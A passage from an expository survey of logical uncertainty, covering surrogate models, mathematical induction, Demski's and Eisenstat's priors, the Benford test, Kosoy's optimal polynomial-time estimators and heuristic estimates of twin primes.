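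In 2000, Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan adapted the method to a slow program f with a fast approximation g. They modeled f(x) as a constant times g(x) plus a correction that follows a Gaussian process. The reasoner runs g many times and f only a few times, then uses the results to estimate how g's error varies with the input. g doesn't have to be equivalent to f, or even agree with it often. If g always outputs a temperature 3 degrees too high, it never agrees with f, but a few runs of f are enough to correct it.

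Probabilistic numerics applies the same reasoning to numerical calculations in general, including integrals and differential equations. Philipp Hennig, Michael Osborne and Hans Kersting set it out in a 2022 textbook, *Probabilistic Numerics*. Fitting a surrogate exactly to n runs takes about n³ steps, so people with many runs use approximate fits, whose error bars usually don't account for the approximation. *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, by Jonathan Wenger and colleagues (2022), gives a method that widens the error bars to include the uncertainty left by stopping the fitting calculation early.

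### Whether checked cases support a general claim

A surrogate relies on a link between neighbouring inputs, and Gottlob Frege doubted that the whole numbers have one. He wrote in 1884 that induction is unreliable in mathematics because there is "none of that uniformity which in other fields" makes it dependable. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, quotes this passage and takes Frege to mean that one can't treat mathematical statements as random draws from a population, because each number has its own properties.

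Alan Baker made a related objection in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007). The cases people check are almost always the smallest ones, so they are a biased sample, and Baker argues that they should not by themselves make anyone more confident in a claim about all numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an obvious challenge to this view, because computers have checked it up to 4 × 10^18 and most mathematicians believe it. Baker replies that they are confident because larger even numbers tend to have more ways of being written as such a sum. There are 2 ways for 10, 28 for 1,000 and 5,402 for a million. If the conjecture were false, one would therefore expect it to fail among small numbers.

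Defenders of induction can answer that scientists face a similar bias, since all their observations come from a small region of space and time. In *Arithmetic, Enumerative Induction and Size Bias* (2021), Alexander Paseau distinguishes several versions of the objection from size and raises difficulties for each. Kurt Gödel thought that checked cases could be strong evidence. His example was the claim that for every n, a nonzero digit appears between the nth and the n²th digits of π. He held that the probability of this claim approaches 1 as the checking continues. George Boolos replied by asking at which n the probability would pass 0.999.

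The answer depends on how likely a false claim is to pass the test, as in Corfield's example of the cone formula. Let b be the probability that a false claim first fails beyond the cases checked. If a claim has probability one half before the test, passing raises it to 1/(1 + b), which is 0.53 if b is 0.9 and 0.99 if b is 0.01. Baker is right that we can conclude little from the number of checked cases alone, but wrong if he means that checked cases never count as evidence. For Goldbach's conjecture b should be low, whereas for π(x) < li(x) it should have been high, because the quantity that matters grows so slowly.

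Mathematicians can sometimes prove that b is low. MacFie mentions the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. A large random map almost always contains a copy of any given small one, so if even one map needed five colours, almost all large maps would too. Before there was a proof, successfully colouring one large random map with four colours was therefore much better evidence than colouring many small ones. For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows that b is at most d/q for one random point.

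Without such a theorem, b is a matter of judgement. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger imagined a paper from around 2100 showing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability above 0.99999. MacFie argues that such figures would be partly subjective, because they depend on which class of problems one places the conjecture in. One can estimate b by choosing a class of similar conjectures that mathematicians have settled and counting how many of the false ones survived the same amount of checking.

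## Learning from a sample of statements already proved or refuted

One way to estimate the probability that an unsettled conjecture is true is to count how often similar conjectures turned out to be true, using the settled ones as training data. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the basic rule. If a statement belongs to a class whose members have been true 25% of the time, and there is no time to work out whether it is true, its probability should be close to 0.25. The rule also applies to a slow target program f that prints 0 or 1. Each settled statement "f(x)=1" is a labelled example, and the same statement about a larger x is a case to predict.

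The proportion of settled statements that are true is a poor guide to the open ones when true statements are harder or easier to settle than false ones. Suppose a class contains 1,000 conjectures, half of them true. A single counterexample is enough to refute a false one, so mathematicians have refuted 400 of the false conjectures but proved only 100 of the true ones. Then 20% of the 500 settled conjectures are true, compared with 80% of the 500 open ones. A learner who applies the 20% rate to the open conjectures will judge each one probably false and be wrong about most of them, even though every label in the sample is correct.

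### Demski's random theories

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) assigns probabilities to sentences by imagining a theory that grows at random. A simple random grammar produces one sentence after another, with short sentences more likely than long ones. Each sentence joins the theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The process never stops, and the prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. (The inductively coherent algorithm described earlier is a later variant, which draws programs that print lists of sentences.)

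The result is coherent. A provable sentence can't contradict a consistent theory, so the theory eventually includes it, and the sentence has probability 1. If A implies B, anything that contradicts B also contradicts A, so a theory that contains A can never rule B out and eventually includes B as well.

No program can carry out the consistency check exactly, so Demski estimates the probability of A by sampling. His procedure builds one random theory after another and stops building each one when it contains A or its negation. After adding each sentence to the t-th theory, the procedure spends time t looking for a contradiction and removes the sentence if it finds one. Every contradiction has a proof of finite length, so undetected contradictions become rarer as t grows. The fraction of theories that contain A then approaches A's prior probability.

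Before that happens, the estimate treats a statement with a very long proof just like an unprovable one, and the statement's probability depends on how well it fits the evidence. A general claim such as "f(x)=g(x) for every x" therefore tends to become more probable as individual cases are confirmed. As with the later variant, confirmed cases alone don't make the claim certain, because some random theories contain every individual case together with "f and g differ somewhere", and no finite proof shows that these statements contradict each other.

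The prior is worse at learning what fraction of statements are true. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn, 2013) describes a failure that Paul Christiano noticed and a MIRI workshop examined. Take 10^100 statements φ(1), φ(2), … with no logical connection between them, and suppose we learn that exactly 90% are true. Any particular φ(i) should then have a probability of about 0.9. But the random process decides the first statements it draws by fair coin flips. After about 2 × 10^99 flips, it has made 10^99 statements false, which is all that the 90% figure allows, so the rest have to be true.

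If the process drew the statements in a uniformly random order, this would do no harm. A fifth of them would get 0.5 and four fifths would get 1, which averages 0.9. But the process tends to draw short sentences first, so the probability of φ(1) stays near 0.5, as does that of φ(c) for any enormous number c with a short formula. In effect, the prior assigns probabilities as if the statements that people can easily write down were exceptions to the general trend. Drawing programs instead of sentences doesn't remove every problem of this kind. *A problem with the modified Demski prior* argues, in a proof sketch with an admitted gap, that the later variant lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction on empirical questions.

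### The Benford test

Garrabrant and colleagues devised a test of whether a method can learn rates, using a sequence of fast-growing powers of 3, written 3↑ⁿ3. The first is 3³ = 27, and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

Under Benford's law, the first digit in many collections of numbers is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which for d = 1 is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. The first digit of 3^k is 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log₁₀ 3 is below log₁₀ 2, and these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 because log₁₀ 3 is irrational. Six of the first 20 powers start with 1. Nobody has proved that the much sparser sequence 3↑ⁿ3 follows the law, but it seems likely. Any other fast-growing sequence that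 does would serve equally well.

A program passes the Benford test if, within a fixed time limit, it gives "3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1" a probability that approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. A programmer could just write 0.301 into the code, so the generalised test requires the program to succeed on every sequence of this kind. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, a preprint with the full proofs, define such a sequence as an *irreducible pattern* with probability p. Its sentences all have a proof or a refutation, a program can recognise them within the time limit, and no program can pick out a subset in which the rate of true sentences stays away from p. More exactly, there is a constant c such that if a program of K bits selects sentences from the pattern, the rate among the first m it selects differs from p by less than

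c·K·√(log log m) / √m.

With c = 1 and natural logarithms, the bound allows a 10-bit program to find a subset whose rate is off by up to 0.15 after 10,000 sentences, but only by up to 0.016 after a million. The bound shrinks just slowly enough that a sequence of real coin flips satisfies it with probability 1.

To judge sentence number N, the algorithm looks for a reference class. A program X describes a candidate class that contains the sentence, and a second program Y picks out a subset, also containing the sentence, in which the rate might be different. The algorithm goes through the earlier sentences that both X and Y accept and tries to settle each within the time limit T(N). If it settles Q of them, of which a fraction F are true, a proposed probability P gets the score

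max( K(X), |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)) ),

where K(X) and K(Y) are the lengths of the programs in bits. For each P and each Y, the algorithm uses the X with the lowest score. It then rates P by the Y that gives the worst result, and returns the P with the best rating.

Suppose X is 20 bits long, Y is 10 bits long, and 30% of the settled cases are true. The proposal P = 0.3 scores 20, the length of X. With 10,000 settled cases, P = 0.5 also scores 20, because the second term is only 1.3. With 100 million cases, that term is 117, so P = 0.5 scores worse than P = 0.3. For this X and Y, the two scores start to differ at about 2.7 million cases.

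The proof that the algorithm passes uses the program Z that recognises the irreducible pattern. With Z as X, the score of the right probability stays below some constant C for every Y. If Z is instead used as Y, every X selects a subset of the pattern, where the rate must approach p, so a wrong P scores higher as the settled cases accumulate. Only finitely many X are shorter than C bits, and a wrong P eventually scores above C with all of them. From then on, the algorithm's answer must be close to p.

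The counting rule also avoids the selection problem in the example of the 1,000 conjectures, because the algorithm stops counting when it reaches a sentence it can't settle in time, instead of skipping it. For example, finding a small factor immediately proves a claim that a number is composite, but refuting such a claim requires proving that the number is prime, which takes longer. Skipping the slow cases would therefore make composites look too common.

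But stopping early leaves a small sample. In the original sequence, people can settle only the first two cases (27 begins with a 2 and 7,625,597,484,987 with a 7). A person who answers 0.301 for the third relies on the wider class of powers of 3. The algorithm can consider that class too, but the proof depends on settled cases from the sequence itself, so it applies only at values of N far beyond any real computation. The algorithm also runs up to N⁴ simulations, which is about 2.6 × 10^120 for a sentence whose number is around 2^100.

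The probabilities for different sentences need not be consistent with each other either. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if we keep adding pairs of "not" to a provable sentence, the probabilities of the resulting sentences tend to 1. If the original sentence is neither provable nor refutable, they don't know whether these probabilities converge.

### The retracted proposal to use a universal prior

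In February 2018, cousin_it (2018) proposed a much simpler idea on the forum LessWrong, in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*. The idea was to apply Solomonoff's prior over bit sequences to a list of mathematical sentences. Bit N of the sequence is 1 if sentence N is provable and 0 if it is refutable. A mechanical search goes through all proofs in order of length, and whenever it settles a sentence, the reasoner conditions the prior on that bit. This also changes the probabilities of all the other bits, and cousin_it hoped they would change sensibly.

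Demski had considered this in 2012 and seen two problems. The prior does not encode that the bits stand for sentences, so it still gives A's negation some probability after someone accepts A. It is also a mixture of programs that print their bits in order, but proofs arrive out of order, and in general no program can list the consequences of a set of axioms in order. cousin_it was not sure that these problems were real. He argued that the prior would learn any computable regularity, including rules such as "if A and 'A implies B' are provable, so is B", and would then predict theorems long before the search found their proofs.

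The researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked which results supported this. The closest she knew of was in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which considers a computable rule that predicts only some of the bits in a sequence and is always right when it does. A normalised version of Solomonoff induction eventually makes the same predictions as the rule on those bits, however irregular the others are. But this result is for bits read in order. If a regularity makes two bits equal, the theorem guarantees that the predictor will eventually get the later one right after seeing everything before it. It doesn't guarantee that the two bits get the same probability while both are unknown, which the proposal needed.

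cousin_it agreed and retracted the post. He had assumed that if a hypothesis starts with a positive probability and the data always match it, its probability must rise to 1. His own counterexample shows that this is false. Let the hypothesis be that all even-numbered bits are 0. Give probability one half to a source that makes every even bit 0 and chooses the odd ones at random, and one half to a source that does the reverse. Now feed in nothing but 0s. The first bit is odd, so the second source predicted it with certainty and the first source with probability 1/2, which lowers the hypothesis to 1/3. The second bit reverses this and brings it back to 1/2. The probability alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever, and before every even bit the mixture gives 0 a probability of only 2/3. A hypothesis about half of the bits can't win against a rival that predicts the other half equally well.

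The counterexample uses a mixture of two sources, so it doesn't refute the claim for the universal prior. cousin_it said he would be surprised if the universal prior failed in this way with computable hypotheses, but he couldn't prove that it didn't. Scott Garrabrant, one of the creators of logical induction, added that any success would depend on which hypotheses are in the mixture. Suppose every even bit is 1 and the odd bits are uncomputable. A hypothesis that predicted the odd bits correctly would gain one bit of credit on each odd bit over a hypothesis that gave it a 50% chance. It could then assign a 90% chance to the next even bit being 0, lose 3.3 bits of credit, and regain them on the next four odd bits.

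Wei Dai, another commenter, raised a problem that would remain even if the missing theorem were true. A short program can search all proofs up to length 10^100, print the right bit for every sentence it settles, and toss a coin for the others. It would fit the data perfectly, because the data consist only of sentences with proofs short enough to find. Most other programs that are about as short and fit as well would be variations on it. After enough data, the prior would therefore give even odds to any sentence whose shortest proof is longer than the cutoff. cousin_it replied that one could switch to a prior that gives more weight to fast programs, such as the speed prior.

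### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

The order in which theorems arrive can also mislead a reasoner. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski shows that someone who chooses which theorems to reveal can raise or lower a Bayesian's probabilities almost at will, without saying anything false.

Suppose a reasoner gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4.

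| A | B | Starting probability | After learning "A implies B" | After learning "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| true | false | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| false | true | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| false | false | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Probability of A | | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Let B be a theorem that the reasoner doesn't recognise as one. Then "A implies B" and "A or B" are also theorems, whether or not A is true, so neither is a reason to revise the probability of A. The manipulator, whom Demski calls a troll, can prove either one without revealing that B is a theorem. If the reasoner later learned B, the probability of A would return to 1/2.

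Learning "A implies B" multiplies the odds on A by P(B | A). With a new B each time and P(B | A) = 1/2, ten such theorems lower the probability of A from 1/2 to 1/1025. Twenty theorems of the form "A or B" can then raise it to 1024/1025. Demski compares the downward step to learning the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses the axiom of choice to prove that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size. Someone who thought this unlikely may doubt the axiom of choice after learning that it implies it.

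The troll can't run out of suitable theorems. Demski credits the proof mainly to Garrabrant. It applies to any reasoner whose probabilities are computable, follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and are above zero for every theorem. Suppose that every theorem B of arithmetic had P(B | A) above 1/2. The negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem, so every refutable sentence would have P(B | A) below 1/2. A program could then compute P(B | A) for any sentence B and output "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The program would always halt, and would output "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable sentence.

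No program can answer yes to every theorem and no to every refutable sentence. If one could, we could write a sentence that means "the program answers no to this very sentence". If the program answers no, the sentence is true and a record of the run proves it, so the program has answered no to a theorem. If it answers yes, the record refutes the sentence, so the program has answered yes to a refutable sentence. At least one theorem B must therefore have P(B | A) of at most 1/2. After the reasoner updates on "A implies B", its new probabilities meet the same conditions, so the argument supplies another such theorem. The same reasoning with "not A" in place of A supplies theorems that raise the probability of A.

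The troll doesn't need theorems this powerful, as Demski notes in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*. If each theorem lowers the odds by only 10%, 66 of them lower the odds by a factor of about 1,000.

If A is undecidable, the swings can go on forever. If f is a slow program that halts, running it would settle the statement "f(x)=1", but until someone finishes the run, the statement's probability can be manipulated in the same way. Demski mainly worries that, even without a malicious person, mathematicians might troll themselves by the order in which they look for proofs.

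### Eisenstat's remedy

Someone told Demski that the problem might be updating on information without considering its source. If a friend shows you ten blue balls from a ball pit, you learn a lot about the pit if the friend picked them at random, but very little if the friend was looking for blue ones. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that accounts for the source in a simple way, and Demski describes it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

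Eisenstat starts with a fixed probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive weight. As in Demski's 2012 prior, the process draws sentences from μ one after another and rejects any that contradict the earlier ones. But it now checks only for contradictions that a truth table can detect, so a computer can always finish the check. The important change is that the reasoner treats the sequence as the order in which somebody will announce the sentences. When a proof of S arrives as the fifth announcement, the reasoner conditions on "the fifth sentence drawn was S" and not merely on "S is true".

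If the announcements so far neither imply nor rule out A, the next sentence drawn is A with probability at least μ(A) and its negation with probability at least μ(not A). The probability of A therefore stays between μ(A) and 1 − μ(not A), whatever theorems the troll has announced. If both weights are 0.05, it stays between 0.05 and 0.95, whereas the probability assigned by the reasoner in the table fell to 1/1025 after ten theorems.

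Suppose, for example, that the troll has announced "A implies B", and only A, B and their negations can come next, with equal weights. A becomes true if the process draws it first (probability 1/4), or if it draws B first and then A before "not A" (1/4 × 1/2), for a total of 3/8. A becomes false if the first draw is "not A" or "not B". If B and its negation instead have a tenth of the weight of A and its negation, the probability that A becomes true rises to 10/22 + 1/22 × 1/2, or about 0.48. The announcement then has little effect, because the process will probably decide A before it gets to B. The troll needs a new B for every step and the weights have to add up to 1, so later steps have less and less effect. By a similar argument, Demski shows that the probabilities converge, and that the limit depends on which sentences somebody eventually announces but not on their order.

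These bounds are of little use for most sentences. Keeping both A and "not A" at 0.05 or more takes up a tenth of the total weight, so at most ten such pairs can have this protection. If x can be any 64-bit number, there are 1.8 × 10^19 statements of the form "f(x)=1", and their average weight is at most 5.4 × 10^(−20). The troll can still move the probability of a typical statement across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objected that protecting only a few members of a family of similar sentences seems unnatural.

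The prior's model of how the speaker chooses what to say also never changes. Even after a thousand announcements that all count against A, it still treats the next one as a draw from μ. Demski calls the prior "dumb" for a related reason. A scientist would infer a hidden law from a pattern in the data, but this prior is built on the assumption that somebody will eventually announce any law that exists.

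### What a listener can believe about an honest speaker

An obvious improvement would be to replace the fixed μ with many hypotheses about how the speaker selects statements, and to learn which one is right. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that a computable reasoner can't do this in full generality. He lists four conditions for a Bayesian listener and claims that no listener can meet all of them:

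- The listener gives some probability to the speaker working through any list of statements that a program could generate.
- The listener is certain of X if the speaker claims X.
- The probabilities of X and "not X" never add up to more than 1.
- A program can compute the listener's probabilities.

Suppose the speaker starts to list the theorems of arithmetic. The first condition gives a positive starting probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is doing this, and that probability rises above 1/2 as the hypothesis's predictions succeed. For any given theorem, the listener then assigns a probability above 1/2 to the speaker eventually claiming it. The second condition therefore requires each theorem to have a probability above 1/2, and the third requires each refutable sentence to have a probability below 1/2. An algorithm that computed the listener's probabilities could then separate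 the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do.

Demski calls the result a theorem or conjecture because the first condition may have to mention a particular order of the list. The listener may find it easy to predict what the speaker will say next but hard to predict what the speaker will say eventually, since a hypothesis that is simple to run one step at a time can have consequences that nobody can compute in advance.

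Kosoy replied that the problem comes from the second condition, which covers everything the speaker will ever say. A listener could instead believe that whatever the speaker says within the next 1,000 steps is true. She would express this as an incomplete hypothesis, which predicts some things and leaves others open. Demski found it unsatisfying that such a listener can't even consider the possibility that the speaker is perfectly honest. But both of them gave up the standard Bayesian assumption that every hypothesis is a complete account of the data. In the discussion, Demski agreed that the result is best understood as a limit on how far anyone can improve Eisenstat's prior. Logical induction avoids this limit by giving up strict Bayesian updating.

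### Hard statements have no labels

A more practical approach is to train a machine-learning model on statements already proved or refuted, then use it to predict whether others are true. Christiano considers this in Arbital's *Learning and logic*. The trainer samples sentences, has the model predict whether each is true, and adjusts the model towards the right answers. But the trainer can only use sentences simple enough to check, so the model gets no training on the harder ones, which are the ones people want its help with.

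Christiano thinks a model might generalise correctly from easy to hard cases of a simple function such as multiplication. Judging mathematical sentences is much messier, and he would not be surprised if many models that do well on easy sentences behaved pathologically on very hard ones. Nobody would notice, because the answers to those sentences can't be checked. The trainer could use people's best guesses about hard sentences as labels, but then the model would learn to predict the guesses.

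A trainer can partly answer this objection by holding back the hardest settled statements, training on the easier ones, and measuring how much accuracy falls as difficulty rises. With naive Fibonacci recursion, for example, the trainer could train on the digits for n up to 50 and test on those for n from 51 to 60. Every new proof of an old conjecture also tests the predictions the model made before the proof existed. These tests can expose a model that generalises badly, but a good result applies only to the levels of difficulty tested. A model that had learned the false rule "π(x) is always below li(x)" would have passed every test up to x = 10^19.

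Sometimes a theorem connects the easy cases to the hard ones. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, for example, used an addition rule to get reliable answers on every input. Logical relations help more generally. Even when nobody can label "f(x)=1" as true or false, each step in computing f(x) connects that statement to simpler ones, and a model that gets it wrong must violate one of these relations. Christiano proposes training a second system to find such inconsistencies.

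None of this is available for the first digit of 3↑³3, because no one can run the computation and no known theorem connects the digit to cases that people can check. The probability of 0.301 that the digit is a 1 rests on the assumption that this power of 3 is typical of the others. Probably nobody will ever find out whether the digit is a 1.

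## Estimating an output with neither a run nor a proof

A reasoner that can neither run a program nor prove anything decisive about its output can still look for the best guess available in the time it has. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives the example of a car with the licence plate 7614829. A friend offers ten to one that the number is composite. Nobody can factor it on the spot, but the prime number theorem gives a number of this size a probability of about 1/ln 7614829, or 6.3%, of being prime. The number is odd, which doubles the probability, and it is not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the probability by 3/2 and then by 5/4. The result is about 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%), well above the 1/11 needed to make the bet worth taking at ten to one.

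Whoever takes the bet loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099. The loss doesn't show that 24% was a bad estimate, but it raises the question of what makes such an estimate good or bad when the true probability is 0.

### The best estimate a fast program can give

Kosoy judges an estimator by its average performance over a class of questions. Let f be the target and, for each size k, let Dₖ be a probability distribution over inputs, such as random k-digit numbers. The error of an estimator P is

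Eₖ(P) = the average of (P(x) − f(x))² over inputs x drawn from Dₖ.

P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if it runs in time polynomial in k and, for every other program Q that does so,

Eₖ(P) ≤ Eₖ(Q) + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k. Without this allowance, a rival could always win at a few sizes by storing the answers.

Scoring estimates by squared error rewards honest probabilities. If f prints 1 on 30% of inputs and no quick computation helps predict which inputs those are, an estimate of 0.3 has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of 0.5 and 0.3 for an estimate of 0. Kosoy claims that no other scoring rule rewards honest estimates of numerical quantities in general, but a wider family of rules, the Bregman divergences, also does.

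The definition needs a class of questions because, for a single question, the best program is one that just prints the right answer. So the 24% describes a method applied to many licence plates, and the figure could be different for another class of numbers.

An optimal estimator's errors have almost no correlation with anything a fast program can compute from the input. Suppose a fast program could tell on which inputs P tends to be too low. Adding a little to P on those inputs would reduce the squared error, so P wasn't optimal. From this idea Kosoy derives several parallels with ordinary probability, under various technical conditions:

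- The estimates are calibrated. If P gives values between a and b on a fraction α of inputs, the average of f on those inputs lies between a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α), for some small ε. With ε = 0.0001, the margin is 0.014 if P does this on half of all inputs and 0.1 if it does so on one in a hundred.
- If two properties exclude each other, adding their estimates gives an optimal estimate that one or the other holds.
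- If two questions are independent, in the sense that the answer to one is no help to a fast program with the other, multiplying their estimates gives an optimal estimate that both answers are yes.
- Dividing the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M gives an optimal estimate of L among inputs that satisfy M, provided M isn't too rare.

The last rule can give a definite answer even when M is false for the given input, as long as its falsity is hard enough to detect. The estimate for M then stays above zero, so dividing by it still makes sense. In classical logic, by contrast, a false premise implies anything, which is how the bettor on a digit of π came to expect a billion dollars.

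### When an optimal estimator exists

Showing that a particular estimator is optimal usually requires proving that no fast program does better, and complexity theorists have few proofs of that kind. Kosoy therefore uses more general arguments to prove that optimal estimators exist, treating input size and the time limit as separate parameters.

The first theorem covers every problem of the kind defined above, but the estimator needs an *advice string*. This is short extra information that may depend on the input size and the time limit but not on the input itself. The advice is the code of the best program of a certain length that runs within the limit. Kosoy calls this construction "rather trivial". Finding the advice, which one can think of as slow preparation that makes every later answer fast, may take an extreme amount of computation or even be impossible for any computer.

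It is harder to show that this program still does nearly as well as any program allowed polynomially more time. The squared error is bounded, so raising the time limit from t to t², then to t⁴ and so on, can't reduce it by a large amount every time. The theorem therefore uses a looser allowance than the ε(k) above. For a given input size, the allowance can't stay above any fixed positive level as the time limit grows, but it may be large at some time limits.

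A second theorem removes the need for advice when a problem has a fast *sampler*, a program that produces random inputs together with answers that are right on average. A sampler can exist even when answering is hard. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and so know the factors of a number that others can't factor. The estimator collects labelled examples from the sampler, tries every program up to a certain length on them, and uses the one with the lowest squared error. With a length limit of l bits, Kosoy uses l⁴ examples. For l = 20, that means running about 2.1 million programs on 160,000 examples each, or 3.4 × 10^11 runs in total. This answers Christiano's worry that hard statements have no labels, but only where somebody can generate questions and answers together.

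Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. One possible example is estimating whether the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1. There is only one question for each n, so a program that always answers 1 has no error wherever the digit is a 1, and a program that always answers 0 has no error everywhere else. An optimal estimator has to match both programs, so it must give almost exactly the right answer every time. An estimate of 0.301 passes the Benford test but doesn't meet this requirement, and if no fast program can find the digits, no estimator without advice can meet it.

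### A bit that no fast program can predict

For some questions in cryptography, the best feasible estimate of the probability that the answer is yes is one half. Let h be a one-way function that never gives the same output for two different inputs. Someone picks two random strings, x and r, of k bits each, and publishes h(x) and r. The question is whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where r has a 1. If x is 1011 and r is 0110, the relevant bits of x are 0 and 1, so the answer is yes.

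The published data determine the answer, because only one x gives the right h(x). A slow program can find x by trying all 2^k possibilities, or about 10^77 when k is 256. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that if h is one-way, no polynomial-time program can guess this bit correctly noticeably more than half the time.

Kosoy shows that the constant estimate 1/2, whose squared error is always 0.25, is therefore optimal. Suppose a fast estimator had an average squared error of 0.24. We could turn it into a guesser by answering "yes" with the estimated probability. The chance of a wrong guess is the average distance between the estimate and the true bit, which is at most √0.24, or about 0.49. The guesser would then be right at least 51% of the time, and if this continued as k grew, it would contradict Goldreich and Levin's theorem.

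The result assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. If they do, knowing every line of a target's code sometimes doesn't help at all to estimate a typical output. This limit applies only to someone who starts from the published data, because whoever picked x can compute the answer immediately.

MacFie arrives at a similar account by asking which bets a limited reasoner should accept. He fixes a resource limit, such as polynomial time, and ranks the functions computable within it by their expected score over a distribution of inputs. His framework is more general than Kosoy's, which he treats as one version of it, because it leaves open whether to use squared error or another proper score, and whether to compare methods on inputs of all sizes or only as input size grows.

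He also explains why the score has to be an average. If we judged each method by its worst input, always answering 1/2 would be optimal for every problem that the reasoner can't solve exactly. Under squared error, that answer loses 0.25 on every input, and a method whose estimate is on the wrong side of 1/2 for even one input loses more than 0.25 on that input. The licence-plate estimate would therefore rate no better than always answering 1/2.

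But an average protects the reasoner only if nobody has chosen the questions with the method in mind. MacFie imagines a seller who posts prices for bets on logical formulas. Each bet pays out if some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes the formula true. He cites a 2007 result by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma. Unless P = NP, for any prices the seller can compute in polynomial time, some polynomial-time buyer makes more than a fixed profit at infinitely many formula sizes. The friend with the licence plates could do something similar by offering bets only on composite numbers that aren't divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

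### Presuming independence

Mathematicians often make good estimates without a proof that they are optimal. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) identifies one rule behind many of these estimates. If we have estimates of X and Y and know of no relation between X and Y, we estimate XY by multiplying the two estimates. If an argument later reveals a relation, we revise the result. Terence Tao stated almost the same rule in 2012.

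Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A number near t is prime with probability about 1/ln t. If "x is prime" and "x+2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln t)². Adding this up for t from 2 to one million gives about 6,250 pairs. (Using the density at one million for the whole range gives only 5,240, because primes are more common among smaller numbers.)

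The two events are related, however. If x is an odd prime, x+2 is odd too. Treating the two parities as independent makes both numbers odd a quarter of the time, when the correct figure is half, so the estimate has to double. The prime 3 lowers the estimate. Under independence, 3 divides neither number with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. In fact this happens for only one of the three possible remainders of x, so the estimate has to be multiplied by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. Each larger prime also lowers the estimate, but by less.

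| Primes taken into account | Correction factor | Estimated twin primes below one million |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 6,250 |
| 2 | 2 | 12,490 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 9,370 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 1.406 | 8,780 |
| 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 1.367 | 8,540 |
| all | 1.320 | 8,250 |

The true count is 8,169. The first estimate is 24% too low and the last is 1% too high. If we again presume that different pairs are independent, the count should typically differ from its expected value by about √8,250, or 91. The actual difference is about 80, so the remaining error looks like chance.

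The last row is the Hardy–Littlewood estimate. Nobody has proved that it stays accurate for larger numbers, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes. The estimate accounts only for the relations between x and x+2 that people have noticed, whereas a proof would have to rule out any others. This makes the estimate much easier to find than a proof, but also leaves it open to revision.

The revision can be drastic. The only pair of primes that differ by 1 is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Yet the naive estimate is again about 6,250 such pairs, and a further presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish chance variation, such as the 80 pairs above, from the possibility that someone notices a new relation. The estimated probabilities cover only chance variation, so even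 a probability of 1 can be revised.

The same kind of reasoning fails less obviously on Fermat's Last Theorem. It puts the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers at 2.8%. Ruling out a = 6 lowers this to 2.3%, and accounting for scaled copies of solutions lowers it to 1.4%. Correcting for how fourth powers spread out then raises it to 1.7%, and correcting for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. There is no solution, so the estimate was reasonable throughout.

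For cubes, the method predicts a solution with probability 1, and about three solutions with numbers up to a million, but there are none. The prediction fails because a formula turns any solution into a larger one. A more careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either.

Euler conjectured in 1769 that a related equation, in which three fourth powers add up to a fourth power, has no solutions. The presumption of independence correctly predicts that it has infinitely many, though they are rare. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴.

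Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory to see how widely the method applies. They estimate that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. This figure doesn't measure how often such arguments are right. They also warn that, without a formal standard, it is hard to say how often one could argue equally well for something false.

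### What a heuristic estimator should do

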